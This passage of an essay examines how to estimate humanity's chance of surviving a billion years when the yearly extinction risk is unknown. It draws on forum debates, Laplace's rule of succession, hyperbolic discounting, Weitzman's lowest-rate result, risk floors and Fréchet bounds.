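| Years survived | Credence that the world is safe | Risk of extinction in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 in 14,400 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 1 in 14,600 |
| 50,000 | 25% | 1 in 19,100 |
| 100,000 | 92% | 1 in 172,000 |
| 200,000 | 99.99% | 1 in 174 million |

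The hazard rate falls to almost nothing, although the risk never changes in either of the two possible worlds. Multiplying the billion yearly chances of survival, each conditional on surviving the years before it, gives 1 percent. Holding the risk fixed at its first-year level would instead give a probability with more than 30,000 zeros after the decimal point.

This answers the charge that Person A is overconfident. Person A would expect the minute risk in a distant century only after learning that humanity had survived until then, which would be strong evidence of safety. Person A need not claim to know today that the century will be safe. Chappell similarly thinks that if humanity had survived to the 50 millionth century, it would be crazy to suddenly expect a one in a thousand chance of extinction.

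Crisford withdrew the objection two days after making it, having realised that the expected value of the future is still enormous if the risk falls only in inverse proportion to time. A risk of 1/N in the Nth century never looks absurdly low for a civilisation that has already lasted N centuries. But very long futures can dominate an expected value because they are so long, even when they are very unlikely. Civilisation is about 100 centuries old, so with a risk of 1/N in each century from now on, its chance of lasting another billion years is 100 in ten million, or 0.001 percent, exactly what AGB's halving rule gives. To get a chance of survival of 1 percent or more, some credence has to go to worlds where the risk falls faster than 1/N or was very low all along.

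Ord and colleagues warn against treating survival as evidence of safety. The Earth's survival of countless natural particle collisions doesn't by itself show that such collisions are harmless, because if they did destroy planets, the only observers left would be on lucky planets, and they would have much the same evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom found this gap in the argument. It is a problem for anyone who infers from humanity's survival so far that the present risk is low. It doesn't affect the total in the example, because the later rows of the table are conditional probabilities that a person can work out before humanity has survived any of those years.

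AGB's rejoinder does reveal a limit to what updating can show. The chance of survival is 1 percent because the person began with 1 percent credence in a safe world. If they had begun with one in a million, long survival would still have raised that credence towards certainty, only later, but the chance of survival as seen from today would have been one in a million. Updating shows that moderate credence in a very long future is consistent, but whether it is reasonable depends on the starting credence.

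### Who has to provide the argument

Christiano thought that most of the disagreement was about whether the pessimist has to point to a risk that is very hard to reduce or the optimist has to show that there isn't one. He observed that both sides can make a conjunction argument. A pessimist can say that a safe world requires every possible risk to be manageable, which is unlikely because there are so many risks. An optimist can say that a risk is irreducible only if every possible way of reducing it fails, which is unlikely because there are so many ways. Christiano regarded this as a stalemate, which he thought was enough to justify uncertainty.

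Both conjunctions have shared causes. One protection could deal with many risks at once, as settling distant planets might, and one human failing, such as an inability to cooperate, could defeat many protections. So we can't tell how likely long-run survival is by counting risks or protections, just as we couldn't by counting years.

After this stalemate, Christiano gave a surprisingly optimistic estimate that humanity has about an even chance of surviving a billion years, even if it never leaves the Earth. He could imagine being argued down to a quarter or an eighth, but thought each further halving would be much harder to justify. AGB's rule involves between sixteen and seventeen halvings. Christiano reasoned that a very stable civilisation is probably possible and that people will probably try to build one, and he compared doubts about this with old doubts about whether computers could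 ever be reliable. He also found stable civilisations intuitively about as plausible as the ways humanity might die out this century without AI being involved. None of this follows from the point about shared causes, so a reader can accept that point and still find an even chance far too high.

AGB had asked what calculation made 99 percent the place to stop. In August 2021, the forum user Linch gave the closest thing to an answer. Linch's forecasting record suggested a failure rate of slightly under 1 percent on new questions where the answer had seemed certain. Other people's records are worse. Linch cited *Expert Political Judgement*, a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which found that political experts were wrong around 15 percent of the time when they were utterly confident. Linch thought that, given this evidence, one might even treat 10 to 90 percent as the range of reasonable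 probabilities for new questions.

This is evidence against casual certainty, but Linch called it a weak argument and still gave less than a 0.1 percent chance that nuclear war or climate change would directly cause human extinction this century. The evidence is limited because forecasters learn their failure rates from questions that resolve within months or years, and nobody has scored a forecast about the next billion years. The same evidence also counts against near-certainty that humanity will become safe.

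### A few percent, and whether anyone has earned it

Later critics of Thorstad have relied more on model uncertainty than on the structure of conjunctions. They mostly agree with him that a constant risk would eventually doom humanity, but they aren't certain that the risk is constant. An earlier post by Chappell, *x-risk agnosticism*, recommends spreading credence over several models of the future. It treats a constant risk per century as possible but "far from a certainty", so some credence must go to futures in which the risk falls to a low level and stays there.

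Matthew Rendall argued similarly, though he was quite pessimistic. In *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), he suspected that humanity is doomed in the long run if it doesn't find "a real game-changer". A week later, in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, he suggested a 5 or 10 percent credence that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. He also noted that some suspected dangers may not exist at all, and quoted the economist Talbot Page's phrase "there is only one 'trial'". If superintelligent AI is impossible, for example, it is impossible in every year, so the risk from it isn't a new gamble each year.

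A reader asked why Rendall chose 5 percent rather than 0.5 or 50. Rendall answered that it was his subjective judgement, though he felt pretty confident that 0.5 percent would be too low. If humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving in a safe world, credences of 0.5, 5 and 50 percent in such a world put the overall chance of survival at no less than 0.45, 4.5 and 45 percent. Even the lowest of these is 450 times AGB's 0.001 percent, so the choice of credence hardly affects the case for rejecting that extreme estimate, although it matters a great deal for judging how likely humanity is to survive.

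In December 2025, Bentham's Bulldog used invented figures to estimate the value of preventing a catastrophe under pessimistic assumptions. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a state of almost no risk is possible and, if it is, a 10 percent chance that after one catastrophe is averted today, nothing else kills humanity before it gets there. The second chance is conditional on the first, so multiplying them is legitimate and gives 1 percent. Preventing the catastrophe is then worth a hundredth of what it would be worth if safety were guaranteed to follow, which Bentham's Bulldog thinks is still immense. He adds that to avoid this conclusion, one must think the chance of reaching such a state is close to zero, which he finds very hard to justify.

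Later that month, Thorstad (2025) replied in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* that Chappell and Bentham's Bulldog assign these probabilities without offering substantial new evidence. He argues that anybody can invent a scenario with enormous stakes and announce a 1 percent credence in it. His example is a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, to which he would assign a probability below 10^-100. He adds that most strong claims about the distant future must have very low probabilities, because there are countless such claims and many are incompatible.

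Thorstad then breaks the time of perils into four claims: existential risk is now startlingly high, perhaps 10 to 20 percent this century; it will drop within a few centuries; the drop will be 10,000- to 100,000-fold; and the risk will then stay low, without exception, for a million or a billion years. He doubts that all four together obviously warrant a probability near 1 percent, or even near 10^-15.

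This conjunction includes the claim that present risk is high, which doesn't have to be true for humanity to last a long time. High present risk matters to Thorstad's opponents because it makes prevention urgent, but humanity could also survive in a world that is already fairly safe and stays so. Chappell guessed in *x-risk agnosticism* that the risk in each century is probably so low that no catastrophe ever happens. The remaining claims may also share a cause, since anything powerful enough to cut the risk by a factor of 100,000 might well be powerful enough to keep it low.

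Thorstad's point about rival hypotheses has the same problem as counting years. Someone can divide the future into a million detailed scenarios, each very improbable, or into two broad ones, in which humanity does or does not become safe. The probability that humanity becomes safe is the sum of the probabilities of all the detailed scenarios in which it does. That sum may be large even though each scenario is very improbable, but it may also be tiny, and adding scenarios that nobody has reason to believe in will not make it large.

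Thorstad's strongest point is his request for direct arguments. Doubt about a constant rate does not by itself amount to 1 percent credence in a rate near zero, and Bentham's Bulldog moves rather quickly from one to the other. In a comment on Thorstad's reply, Chappell said that his numbers were only illustrative and that he had not been trying to persuade anyone who thinks the right probability is negligible. He wanted to show that calling the time of perils "probably false" is not enough, because a hypothesis can be probably false and still have a 1 percent chance of being true. He is right, and anyone defending an estimate like 0.001 percent has to argue for a much stronger claim.

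The reply from shared causes does not show that survival is likely. It sets a minimum, which is only as high as the probability of a safe world. The same reasoning also sets a maximum. Let D be the claim that humanity's world contains some lasting danger that nobody will ever remove. Then

P(S) ≤ 1 − P(D) × P(extinction within a billion years given D)

Someone who is 60 percent sure that such a danger exists, and certain that it would be fatal within a billion years, can give survival at most a 40 percent chance. If they also think there is a 1 percent chance that the world is safe, and a 90 percent chance of survival if it is, their credence in survival must be between 0.9 percent and 40 percent.

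Daniel defended moderate credences as much as anyone in the original discussion, but he did not think there was very strong evidence that the risk would ever fall low enough for humanity to last a billion years. He was about 90 percent confident that nothing in the next ten years would push his credence in civilisation lasting that long below 0.1 percent. However, he said he would start to feel sceptical of anybody who claimed that no evidence could bring their own credence below 40 percent.

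## How fast survival falls when the yearly risk is unknown

Daniel and the others were defending credences that depend on the yearly risk of extinction, which nobody has measured. A person who doesn't know the risk can still divide their credence among its possible values, and how they divide it determines how quickly their credence in survival falls as the period gets longer.

Suppose that the hazard rate is a constant, λ, whose value nobody knows. The same λ applies in every year, so it is a shared cause of every year's outcome. Given λ, the years are independent, and the chance of surviving t years is e^(−λt), which is almost the same as (1 − λ)^t when λ is small. If the possible rates are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, with credences p₁, p₂ and so on, the overall chance of survival is the average of the chances at each rate:

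S(t) = p₁ × e^(−λ₁t) + p₂ × e^(−λ₂t) + …

If λ could take any value in a continuous range, the sum becomes an integral:

S(t) = ∫ f(λ) e^(−λt) dλ

Here f(λ) is the density of a person's credence at each rate λ. A prior is the distribution of credence a person holds before seeing the evidence.

### Why the average rate gives too low a figure

When the yearly risk is unknown, calculating survival from the average of the possible rates understates the chance of survival. Suppose that 0.05 percent and 0.15 percent a year are equally likely. At the average rate of 0.1 percent, humanity has a 0.0045 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years. But its chance is 0.67 percent at the lower rate and 0.00003 percent at the higher one, and the average of these two chances is 0.34 percent, about 74 times as high. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of survival is already so close to zero that a higher rate can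 hardly reduce it, while a lower rate can raise it a great deal.

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which applies to any curve that bends upwards, as e^(−λt) does when plotted against λ. Such a curve never dips below a straight line that touches it at one point. If m is the average rate, the line that touches the curve at m gives

e^(−λt) ≥ e^(−mt) × (1 − (λ − m)t)

Now average both sides over the possible rates. The differences between λ and m cancel out, because m is the average, and what remains is

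S(t) ≥ e^(−mt)

If the yearly rate is constant but unknown, the chance of survival is therefore never lower than it would be if the rate were known to equal its average. This comparison holds the average fixed. Someone who becomes less sure of the rate by giving more weight only to higher values also raises the average, so their estimate of the chance of survival may fall.

### Three beliefs about a risk of 0.1 percent

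The biologist Peter Sozou worked out a version of this average with a very simple form in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (1998), which studies why people value delayed rewards as they do. A reward that may vanish before it arrives is worth less than one in hand, and if the risk of losing it is known and constant, its value should fall exponentially with the delay. In experiments, people instead value rewards as if the risk were lower for longer delays. Sozou supposed that the risk is constant but that nobody is sure what it is.

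His prior is an exponential distribution, which puts the most credence near zero and steadily less on higher rates. If its average is k, then

S(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = 1 / (1 + kt)

The two exponentials combine into e^(−λ(t + 1/k)), whose integral over λ from zero to infinity is 1/(t + 1/k). Dividing by k gives 1/(1 + kt), which is a hyperbola. Averages of exponentials often look roughly like a hyperbola, but this prior produces one exactly, as Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016) note in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*.

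A hyperbola falls much more slowly than an exponential curve. The table compares three people who all put the yearly risk at about 0.1 percent on average. The first is certain of that figure. The second has Sozou's prior. The third gives 95 percent credence to 0.1 percent and 5 percent to one in ten billion.

| Belief about the yearly risk | 100 years | 10,000 years | 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
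| Certain that it is 0.1% | 90.5% | 0.005% | more than 434,000 zeros after the decimal point |
| Exponential prior with an average of 0.1% | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0.0001% |
| 95% credence in 0.1%, 5% in one in ten billion | 91.0% | 5.0% | 4.5% |

The three people's estimates of the chance of surviving a century differ by half a percentage point, so surviving one would give almost no evidence about which person is right. Over 10,000 years the second person is the most hopeful, because the exponential prior puts substantial credence on yearly risks somewhat below 0.1 percent. From about 19,000 years onwards the third person is more hopeful, and at a billion years the third person's survival probability is 45,000 times the second's. This is because surviving that long requires a yearly risk of roughly less than one in a billion, and the second person's credence in such a low risk is one in a million,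 compared with 5 percent for the third person.

The third person's 5 percent at 10,000 years doesn't match either of the rates they consider possible, since survival is almost impossible at one rate and almost certain at the other. Max Daniel described this in his exchange with AGB. He thought a person's overall credences might look inconsistent under any single model, because different models rule out different things.

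### A falling estimate of an unchanging risk

All three people believe that the true rate is constant. Safe years count against high rates, though, so the second and third will lower their estimates as time passes, like the person who started with 1 percent credence in a safe world. After t years of survival, a rate's share of the remaining credence is proportional to p × e^(−λt), and the estimated risk for the next year is the average rate with those shares as weights. For Sozou's prior this works out as

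h(t) = k / (1 + kt)

The second person initially estimates the yearly risk at 0.1 percent. That estimate falls to 0.05 percent after 1,000 years of survival and to 0.009 percent after 10,000 years.

The same effect appears in repair records. In a 1963 analysis, reprinted as Proschan (2000), *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, Frank Proschan studied how long the air-conditioning systems in a fleet of jet aeroplanes ran between failures. In the pooled data, the failure rate seemed to fall with time, as if the equipment improved with use. He found that each aeroplane had a constant failure rate but the rates differed, so the short intervals came mostly from the unreliable aeroplanes and the long ones mostly from the reliable ones.

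Proschan's result holds for any mixture of different constant failure rates. Mi (1998), in *A new explanation of decreasing failure rate of a mixture of exponentials*, says that people sometimes see it as a paradox, and explains that strong items make up a growing share of those still working.

The pooled rate can fall even when most individual rates are rising. Gurland and Sethuraman (1994), in *How Pooling Failure Data May Reverse Increasing Failure Rates*, give an example in which 95 percent of the items have a failure rate that grows exponentially with age. The other 5 percent have a constant rate, one-twentieth of the first group's starting rate. The pooled rate begins to fall almost immediately because the first group fails so quickly. Similarly, a person who has 95 percent credence that the risk of extinction is rising could still expect to lower their estimate of that risk if humanity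 survives. A falling estimate is therefore poor evidence that the risk is falling.

Anyone with a fleet's records can count how many of its aeroplanes are reliable, but humanity has only one history, and the mixture exists only in somebody's credences. We also can't tell from a survival curve whether such a mixture is the right description. Dasgupta and Maskin (2004), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, contrast Sozou's theory of a constant but unknown risk with a simpler theory in which the risk actually declines over time. If the risk declined as k/(1 + kt), the two theories would give the same chance of surviving any span.

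### Laplace's rule and the halving rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had solved a closely related problem two centuries before Sozou. Suppose that something has survived n years in a row, that each year carries the same unknown chance of survival, q, and that every value of q from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the outset. The initial chance of surviving n years is the average of qⁿ, which is 1/(n + 1). The initial chance of surviving n + 1 years is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of surviving the next year, given survival so far:

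P(survive the next year) = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. The chance of surviving the next year is two thirds after one safe year and 99 percent after 98. The rule is a special case of Sozou's formula, because treating all values of q as equally likely is the same as putting an exponential prior with a mean of 1 per year on the hazard rate, −ln q.

*Universal Doomsday* gave each threat a separate unknown fraction of this kind, which made the average chance of surviving seventeen threats about one in 130,000. If a single unknown fraction applied to all seventeen, Laplace's calculation would make it one in 18. Both calculations assume the same ignorance about each threat and differ only in whether the threats share a cause.

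By Laplace's rule, the chance of surviving N more years after surviving n is (n + 1)/(n + N + 1). Civilisation is about 10,000 years old, so its chance of lasting another 10,000 years is 10,001 in 20,001, or almost exactly one half. Its chance of lasting another billion years is 0.001 percent. These are AGB's figures. Counting in centuries instead of years gives almost the same answers, although the unit would have mattered a great deal at the beginning, because the rule gives even odds of surviving the first year if we count in years, but the same odds of surviving the whole first century if we count in centuries.

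The match follows from the shape of AGB's halving rule. If the chance of reaching a given age halves each time that age doubles, it must be 10,000 divided by the age. Civilisation's age t years from now will be 10,000 + t, and so

S(t) = 10,000 / (10,000 + t) = 1 / (1 + t/10,000)

The halving rule gives exactly Sozou's curve with k equal to one in 10,000. Someone who uses it calculates the same survival chances as someone who thinks the yearly risk is constant but unknown, and whose prior for that risk is exponential with an average of 0.01 percent.

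The halving rule already allows for a cause shared across years, so Christiano's objection to multiplying yearly chances doesn't apply to it. The remaining dispute is about the prior. AGB's prior implies a credence of one in 100,000 that the yearly risk is below one in a billion, and the chance of surviving a billion years is also one in 100,000.

### Why the lowest rate governs the far future

The same mathematics arises when economists value long-term projects such as limiting climate change. They use a discount rate to convert future benefits into present values, but nobody knows what the right rate will be centuries from now. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued for averaging the possible discount factors, meaning how much a future dollar is worth today, rather than the possible rates.

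Suppose the discount rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 7 percent a year. A payment of $1,000 due in 200 years is worth about $135 today at the lower rate and less than a tenth of a cent at the higher, for an average of about $68. At the average rate of 4 percent, the payment would be worth 34 cents. It would be worth $68 at a known rate of 1.35 percent, which is already close to the lower of the two possible rates.

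Weitzman showed that the effective rate at time t is an average of the possible rates, with weights proportional to p × e^(−rt) when each rate r is constant. The weight on every higher rate shrinks towards zero relative to the weight on the lowest, so the effective rate eventually falls to the lowest possible rate. If the possible rates are constant, the effective rate falls at a speed equal to their variance under the current weights, so it stops falling once only one rate has any weight. The estimate of risk in the previous examples falls in the same way, with chances of survival in place of discount factors. The proof also covers rates that change over time, as long as the rate in each scenario approaches a limit.

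Economists still dispute the rule as a way of valuing projects. *Gamma discounters are short-termist* (Gollier, 2016) shows that no social preference within the standard expected utility framework supports it in general, whereas Freeman (2010) concludes that Weitzman was right within the economy he described. They disagree about how to compare money at different dates. This problem doesn't arise for chances of survival, because the laws of probability require anyone with several hypotheses to average the chance of survival under each.

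Weitzman's result requires the differences between scenarios to last. He notes that if rates keep returning very slowly to a common average, his conclusion holds for distant centuries but fails for more distant millennia. The same applies to extinction. The third person in the earlier table has a 5 percent chance of surviving 10,000 years because one unknown rate applies throughout. If the rate were instead drawn again every thousand years, with the same 95 and 5 percent chances each time, humanity would have a 40 percent chance of surviving each millennium and only about a 0.01 percent chance of surviving ten in a row.

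Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, brought Weitzman's result into the debate about extinction in a reply to a forum post called "The discount rate is not zero". He argued that humanity is more than 50 percent likely to reach a robust state in which the risk of catastrophe is close to zero. With those odds, he wrote, civilisation's life expectancy is very long, and on a logarithmic scale almost as long as if safety were certain. Doubt about reaching such a state reduces life expectancy by what he called "a constant factor penalty" rather than an exponential decay. A 50 percent chance of safety halves the life expectancy, and a 5 percent chance divides it by twenty.

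Under the third person's belief, humanity has an even chance of being gone within about 750 years, yet its life expectancy is about 500 million years. Nearly all of that expectancy comes from the 5 percent credence in a yearly risk of one in ten billion, at which humanity would last ten billion years on average. Shulman concluded that anyone who expects a short future must be more than 99 percent sure that humanity will never reach a safe state, and he found such confidence quite implausible.

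His argument combines a theorem with a judgement about how likely a robust state is. The theorem shows that the lowest rate eventually accounts for most of the remaining chance of survival, however little credence it has. If the third person's credence in the low rate were one in a million instead of 5 percent, this would happen after about 13,800 years instead of 2,900. The survival curve would be nearly flat from then on, but at a height of one in a million. A pessimist can therefore accept the theorem while thinking a robust state very unlikely.

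### How much credence belongs near zero

A family of priors called gamma distributions shows how much depends on this choice. Their density is proportional to λ^(α−1) × e^(−λ/β), where α sets the shape and β the scale, and the average rate is αβ. The integral again has a simple answer:

S(t) = (1 + βt)^(−α)

Setting α to 1 gives Sozou's exponential prior. A smaller α puts more credence on risks near zero, and a larger α concentrates it around the average. Every row of the next table has an average risk of 0.1 percent a year.

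| Shape α | Credence in a yearly risk below one in a billion | 100 years | 10,000 years | 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21% | 93.3% | 63% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.08% | 91.3% | 22% | 0.07% |
| 1 | 1 in a million | 90.9% | 9.1% | 1 in a million |
| 2 | 1 in 500 billion | 90.7% | 2.8% | 1 in 250 billion |
| 10 | 3 × 10^-57 | 90.5% | 0.1% | 10^-50 |

The chances of surviving a century all lie within three percentage points of each other, but the chances of surviving a billion years range from one in five to practically nothing. In the first four rows, the figure in the last column is between about nine tenths and twice the credence in a yearly risk below one in a billion. For these priors, the chance of surviving a billion years is therefore roughly the credence the person initially gave to a minute risk.

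Long survival doesn't correct a poor choice of α. Surviving T years multiplies the density by e^(−λT), which changes the distribution's scale but not its shape. Suppose several people start with very vague gamma priors that differ only in α, and all update on the same 10,000 years of civilisation. The probability they give to civilisation surviving another billion years is about 32 percent if α is 0.1, 0.3 percent if it is 0.5, 0.001 percent if it is 1, and one in ten billion if it is 2.

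Even the wording of the Lindy rule can change α. AGB gave civilisation an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has, which makes α equal to 1. Another version makes the *expected* future lifetime proportional to present age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signs of alien technology might last, uses that version and derives a steeper curve. If the expected future lifetime equals the present age, α is 2, and civilisation's chance of lasting another 10,000 years drops from 50 to 25 percent. Its chance of lasting a billion years drops by a factor of 100,000.

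In AGB's version, the survival curve 1/(1 + t/10,000) also gives an infinite expected remaining lifetime, because each further doubling of civilisation's age adds about 6,900 years to the total. The first billion years contribute only about 115,000. *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* finds a similar effect in climate economics, where an infinitesimal probability of a discount rate near zero makes the expected present cost of future damage grow without limit. With α at 2 and an average risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity's expected lifetime is just 2,000 years, so the expected lifetime can depend almost entirely on a region of the prior that nobody has examined.

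This gives the pessimist a serious objection to averaging over unknown rates. At a billion years, the resulting chance of survival mostly repeats an assumption about rates near zero, so it doesn't follow from ignorance alone. Thorstad's complaint that probabilities need arguments applies to the 5 percent in the third person's belief. When Weitzman wanted a spread of discount rates for a later paper, *Gamma Discounting* (2001), he could at least survey economists. The paper reports that 2,160 of them gave opinions, which varied enough to make the effective rate decline significantly over time. But a survey records what people believe, and they could not have come close to checking a risk of one in a billion a year.

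The objection counts equally against AGB's 0.001 percent. Sozou's exponential prior came from work on delayed rewards, and being easy to integrate is no reason to think it describes extinction risk. Laplace's assumption that all yearly survival chances are equally likely does not rest on any fact about civilisations either. Anyone who uses the halving rule makes an assumption about rates near zero without having to state it.

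Suppose someone accepts AGB's prior but moves 1 percent of their credence to a risk so low that it can count as zero. The chance they give to surviving the next 10,000 years rises only from 50 to 50.5 percent, but the chance they give to surviving a billion years rises a thousandfold, from 0.001 to about 1 percent. Even 10,000 more years of survival would do little to settle the disagreement, so AGB and Christiano would have to argue about what could make the risk that low and how likely that is.

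## When multiplication does justify an extreme probability

Anyone who gives some credence to a risk near zero cannot take a long product of survival chances at face value. But when there are strong grounds for ruling out such a low risk, multiplying gives an extreme probability that a careful person can accept. Any one of three conditions is enough: we know the rate almost for certain, the risk cannot fall below some level above zero, or the hazard rates add up to a large enough total in every scenario worth taking seriously.

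### A rate known almost for certain

Suppose a person is nearly sure that the hazard rate is h in every period, and that the periods are independent given this rate. Let δ be the credence they give to everything else. At worst for their argument, survival is certain if they are wrong about the rate, so

S(N) ≤ (1 − h)^N + δ

The first term shrinks as N grows, but δ stays the same. To claim a chance below one in a million, the person needs a δ below one in a million, unless they can say something about survival in the other cases.

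Physicists can meet this standard for radioactive decay. A nucleus of manganese-56 has an even chance of decaying within about 2.6 hours, its half-life, however long it has already lasted. Its chance of lasting 34 half-lives, or about three and a half days, is 2^-34, or about one in 17 billion. *Large-Time Exponential Decay and "Hidden Variables"* reports a direct check, in which the intensity of gamma rays from manganese-56 showed no large deviation from exponential decay during the first 34 half-lives.

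This check is also evidence that the nuclei all have the same rate. If their rates differed, the decay would slow down, as the pooled failure rate of Proschan's aeroplanes did. If even one nucleus in a million had a half-life ten times as long, the radiation at the end would have been about 160 times too strong.

The figure still applies only if the nucleus is manganese-56. If there is a one in a million chance that someone has picked a manganese-55 atom by mistake, which is stable, the chance that their atom is still there after 34 half-lives is about one in a million, or 17,000 times the product.

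### A risk floor in every possible future

A risk floor is a level, ε, that the hazard rate never falls below in any possible future, whatever people do. In any particular world, the chain rule makes the chance of surviving N periods a product of N factors of the form 1 − h. Every hazard rate h is at least ε, so every factor is at most 1 − ε. This is true in each possible world, and an average over worlds can't be higher than the highest of them. Therefore

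S(N) ≤ (1 − ε)^N

The proof holds however the years are related. Shared causes can make some worlds much more dangerous than others, but no world's chance of survival can exceed this limit.

The higher the floor, the lower the limit on the chance of survival. A floor of one in a billion per year still allows a 37 percent chance of lasting a billion years. The floor must be at least about one in 72 million per year to guarantee a chance below one in a million over that span. Anyone who isn't certain that the floor exists must add their credence that it doesn't to the limit, as with δ above.

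The average risk can be high even when the floor is very low. Someone with 95 percent credence in a yearly risk of 0.1 percent and 5 percent credence in a risk of one in ten billion has an average close to 0.1 percent, but their beliefs only support a floor of one in ten billion.

Jagers (2011), in *Extinction, Persistence, and Evolution*, proves that a floor exists in a simple model of a population. Each individual lives for one season and leaves either two offspring or none. When there are k individuals, each has a chance of K/(K + k) of leaving two, where K is roughly the number that the habitat can support. Small populations therefore tend to grow and large ones to shrink. The population dies out in a season if every individual leaves no offspring, and the chance of this is

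(k / (K + k))^k ≥ e^(−K)

whatever the value of k. The chance of lasting more than n seasons is then at most (1 − e^(−K))^n, even though the population's size in one season depends heavily on its size in the season before.

If K is 10, the floor on extinction risk per season is about one in 22,000, and the chance of lasting a million seasons is at most about 2 × 10^-20. If K is 50, the floor is about one in 5 × 10^21, and the upper limit on the chance of lasting a billion seasons is still within a trillionth of 100 percent. One of Jagers's simulated populations with K at 50 was still alive after 10,000 generations. Proving that a floor exists therefore establishes little about survival over a given span unless its value is also known.

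### Hazard rates that add up to infinity

Extinction can be certain even without a floor. The risk may fall for ever, getting as close to zero as anyone likes, and still add up to certain death if it falls too slowly. This follows from the fact that 1 − h is never greater than e^(−h). Replacing every factor in the chain rule gives

S(N) ≤ e^(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N))

If the sum of the hazard rates grows without limit, the chance of survival goes to zero.

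If the sum of the hazards is finite and no single hazard equals 1, a civilisation has some chance of surviving forever. Because the sum is finite, the hazards after some point add up to less than one half. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so a civilisation that reaches that point has a better than even chance of never dying out. It also has some chance of reaching that point, since only a finite number of periods come before it and none has a hazard of 1.

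Two series show the difference. Suppose first that the risk in period k is 1/(k + 1)², which is a quarter in the first period, a ninth in the second and a sixteenth in the third. Most of the terms in the product cancel:

(1×3)/(2×2) × (2×4)/(3×3) × … × N(N+2)/(N+1)² = (N + 2) / (2(N + 1))

As N grows, this approaches one half. Now suppose that the risk is 1/(k + 1), so that it starts at a half and falls to a third and then a quarter. The product is

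1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × N/(N + 1) = 1/(N + 1)

which approaches zero.

| Periods | Chance of survival if the risk is 1/(k + 1)² | Chance of survival if the risk is 1/(k + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 50.00005% | 0.0001% |
| For ever | 50% | 0% |

Lasting survival therefore requires the risk to fall fast enough. The hazards in the last column are those of Laplace's rule, so anyone who applies that rule forever is committed to predicting eventual extinction, though it may take a very long time.

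The hazards in the sum must be conditional on survival so far. If the events in an endless sequence are independent and their probabilities add up to infinity, infinitely many of them are certain to happen. Chung and Erdős discuss this standard theorem in *On the Application of the Borel-Cantelli Lemma*, and recall Émile Borel's observation that independence is unnecessary if one adds up the probability of each event given that none of the earlier ones has happened. For extinction, that conditional probability is the hazard rate.

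Without the condition, the test can fail badly. In the earlier example of a 0.1 percent chance that every year is lethal, the unconditional yearly chances add up to infinity, but humanity has a 99.9 percent chance of surviving forever. The hazard rates add up to only 0.1 percent.

Chung and Erdős found Borel's condition too strict for many purposes and proved a theorem with weaker conditions. One is roughly that a long run without the event can't permanently push its later chances below a fixed fraction of what they were before. Giving some credence to a permanently safe world violates this condition, because a long enough run of safe years makes permanent safety almost certain.

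*Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) describes one way to make the hazards fall fast enough. An entity can make copies of itself in different places. If the copies face independent risks, the entity has some chance of surviving forever as long as the number of copies grows with the logarithm of time, which is very slow.

In a simplified case, each copy independently has a 10 percent chance of being lost in any period, and the entity replaces lost copies before the next period begins. With n copies, the chance of losing them all in the same period is 0.1^n. Keeping about 2 × log₁₀ k copies in period k makes that chance 1/k², and these chances add up to a finite total. This takes only 12 copies in the millionth period and 18 in the billionth. But if each period also has a chance ε of a single event that destroys every copy, the chance of losing them all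 is at least ε, however many copies there are.

Similarly, a population's risk of extinction can fall as it grows. In a model in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, exponential growth makes this risk fall exponentially, so some populations escape extinction and grow essentially for ever. Conversely, Jagers proves that, in general, if a population below any given size always has at least some minimum chance of eventually dying out, it must either die out or grow without limit. Such a population can't last for ever if its expected size stays bounded.

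These results about eternity have little bearing on survival over a billion years, which depends on the total hazard by the end of that period. The total has to reach 13.8 to guarantee a chance of survival below one in a million. Under AGB's halving rule it reaches about 11.5, which corresponds to the familiar 0.001 percent chance. The total must also be high in every world to which a person gives more than negligible credence, since even a small credence in a safe world sets a minimum for the overall probability of survival.

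### What the yearly chances show by themselves

Often nobody has shown that any of these conditions holds, and all we have is a separate probability for each event. The limits on what these can tell us are called the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

1 − (sum of the chances of failure) ≤ P(all the events happen) ≤ the smallest single chance

If the expression on the left is negative, the lower bound is zero. The upper bound holds because the events can't all happen unless the least likely one does. The lower bound holds because the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual chances of failure.

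| Years at 99.9% each | Lowest possible chance of surviving them all | Chance if the years are independent | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 99.004% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 90% | 90.5% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 36.8% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0.005% | 99.9% |

Both ends of the range for 1,000 years are possible. The chance of survival is 99.9 percent if a single danger makes either all of the years lethal or none of them. It is zero if exactly one of the thousand years is lethal and every year is equally likely to be that year.

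If the chance of surviving each year is 99.9 percent, the chance of surviving every year could also be as high as 99.9 percent, however many years we add. So those yearly chances alone can't show that survival is unlikely, even over a billion years. Yearly chances can sometimes show that survival is very likely. If each of a thousand years has a one in a billion chance of being lethal, the chance of surviving them all is at least 99.9999 percent, however the years are connected. Proving that a conjunction is nearly impossible therefore requires independence or some other fact about how its parts are connected, while proving that it is nearly certain doesn't.

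### When the product is too low and when it is too high

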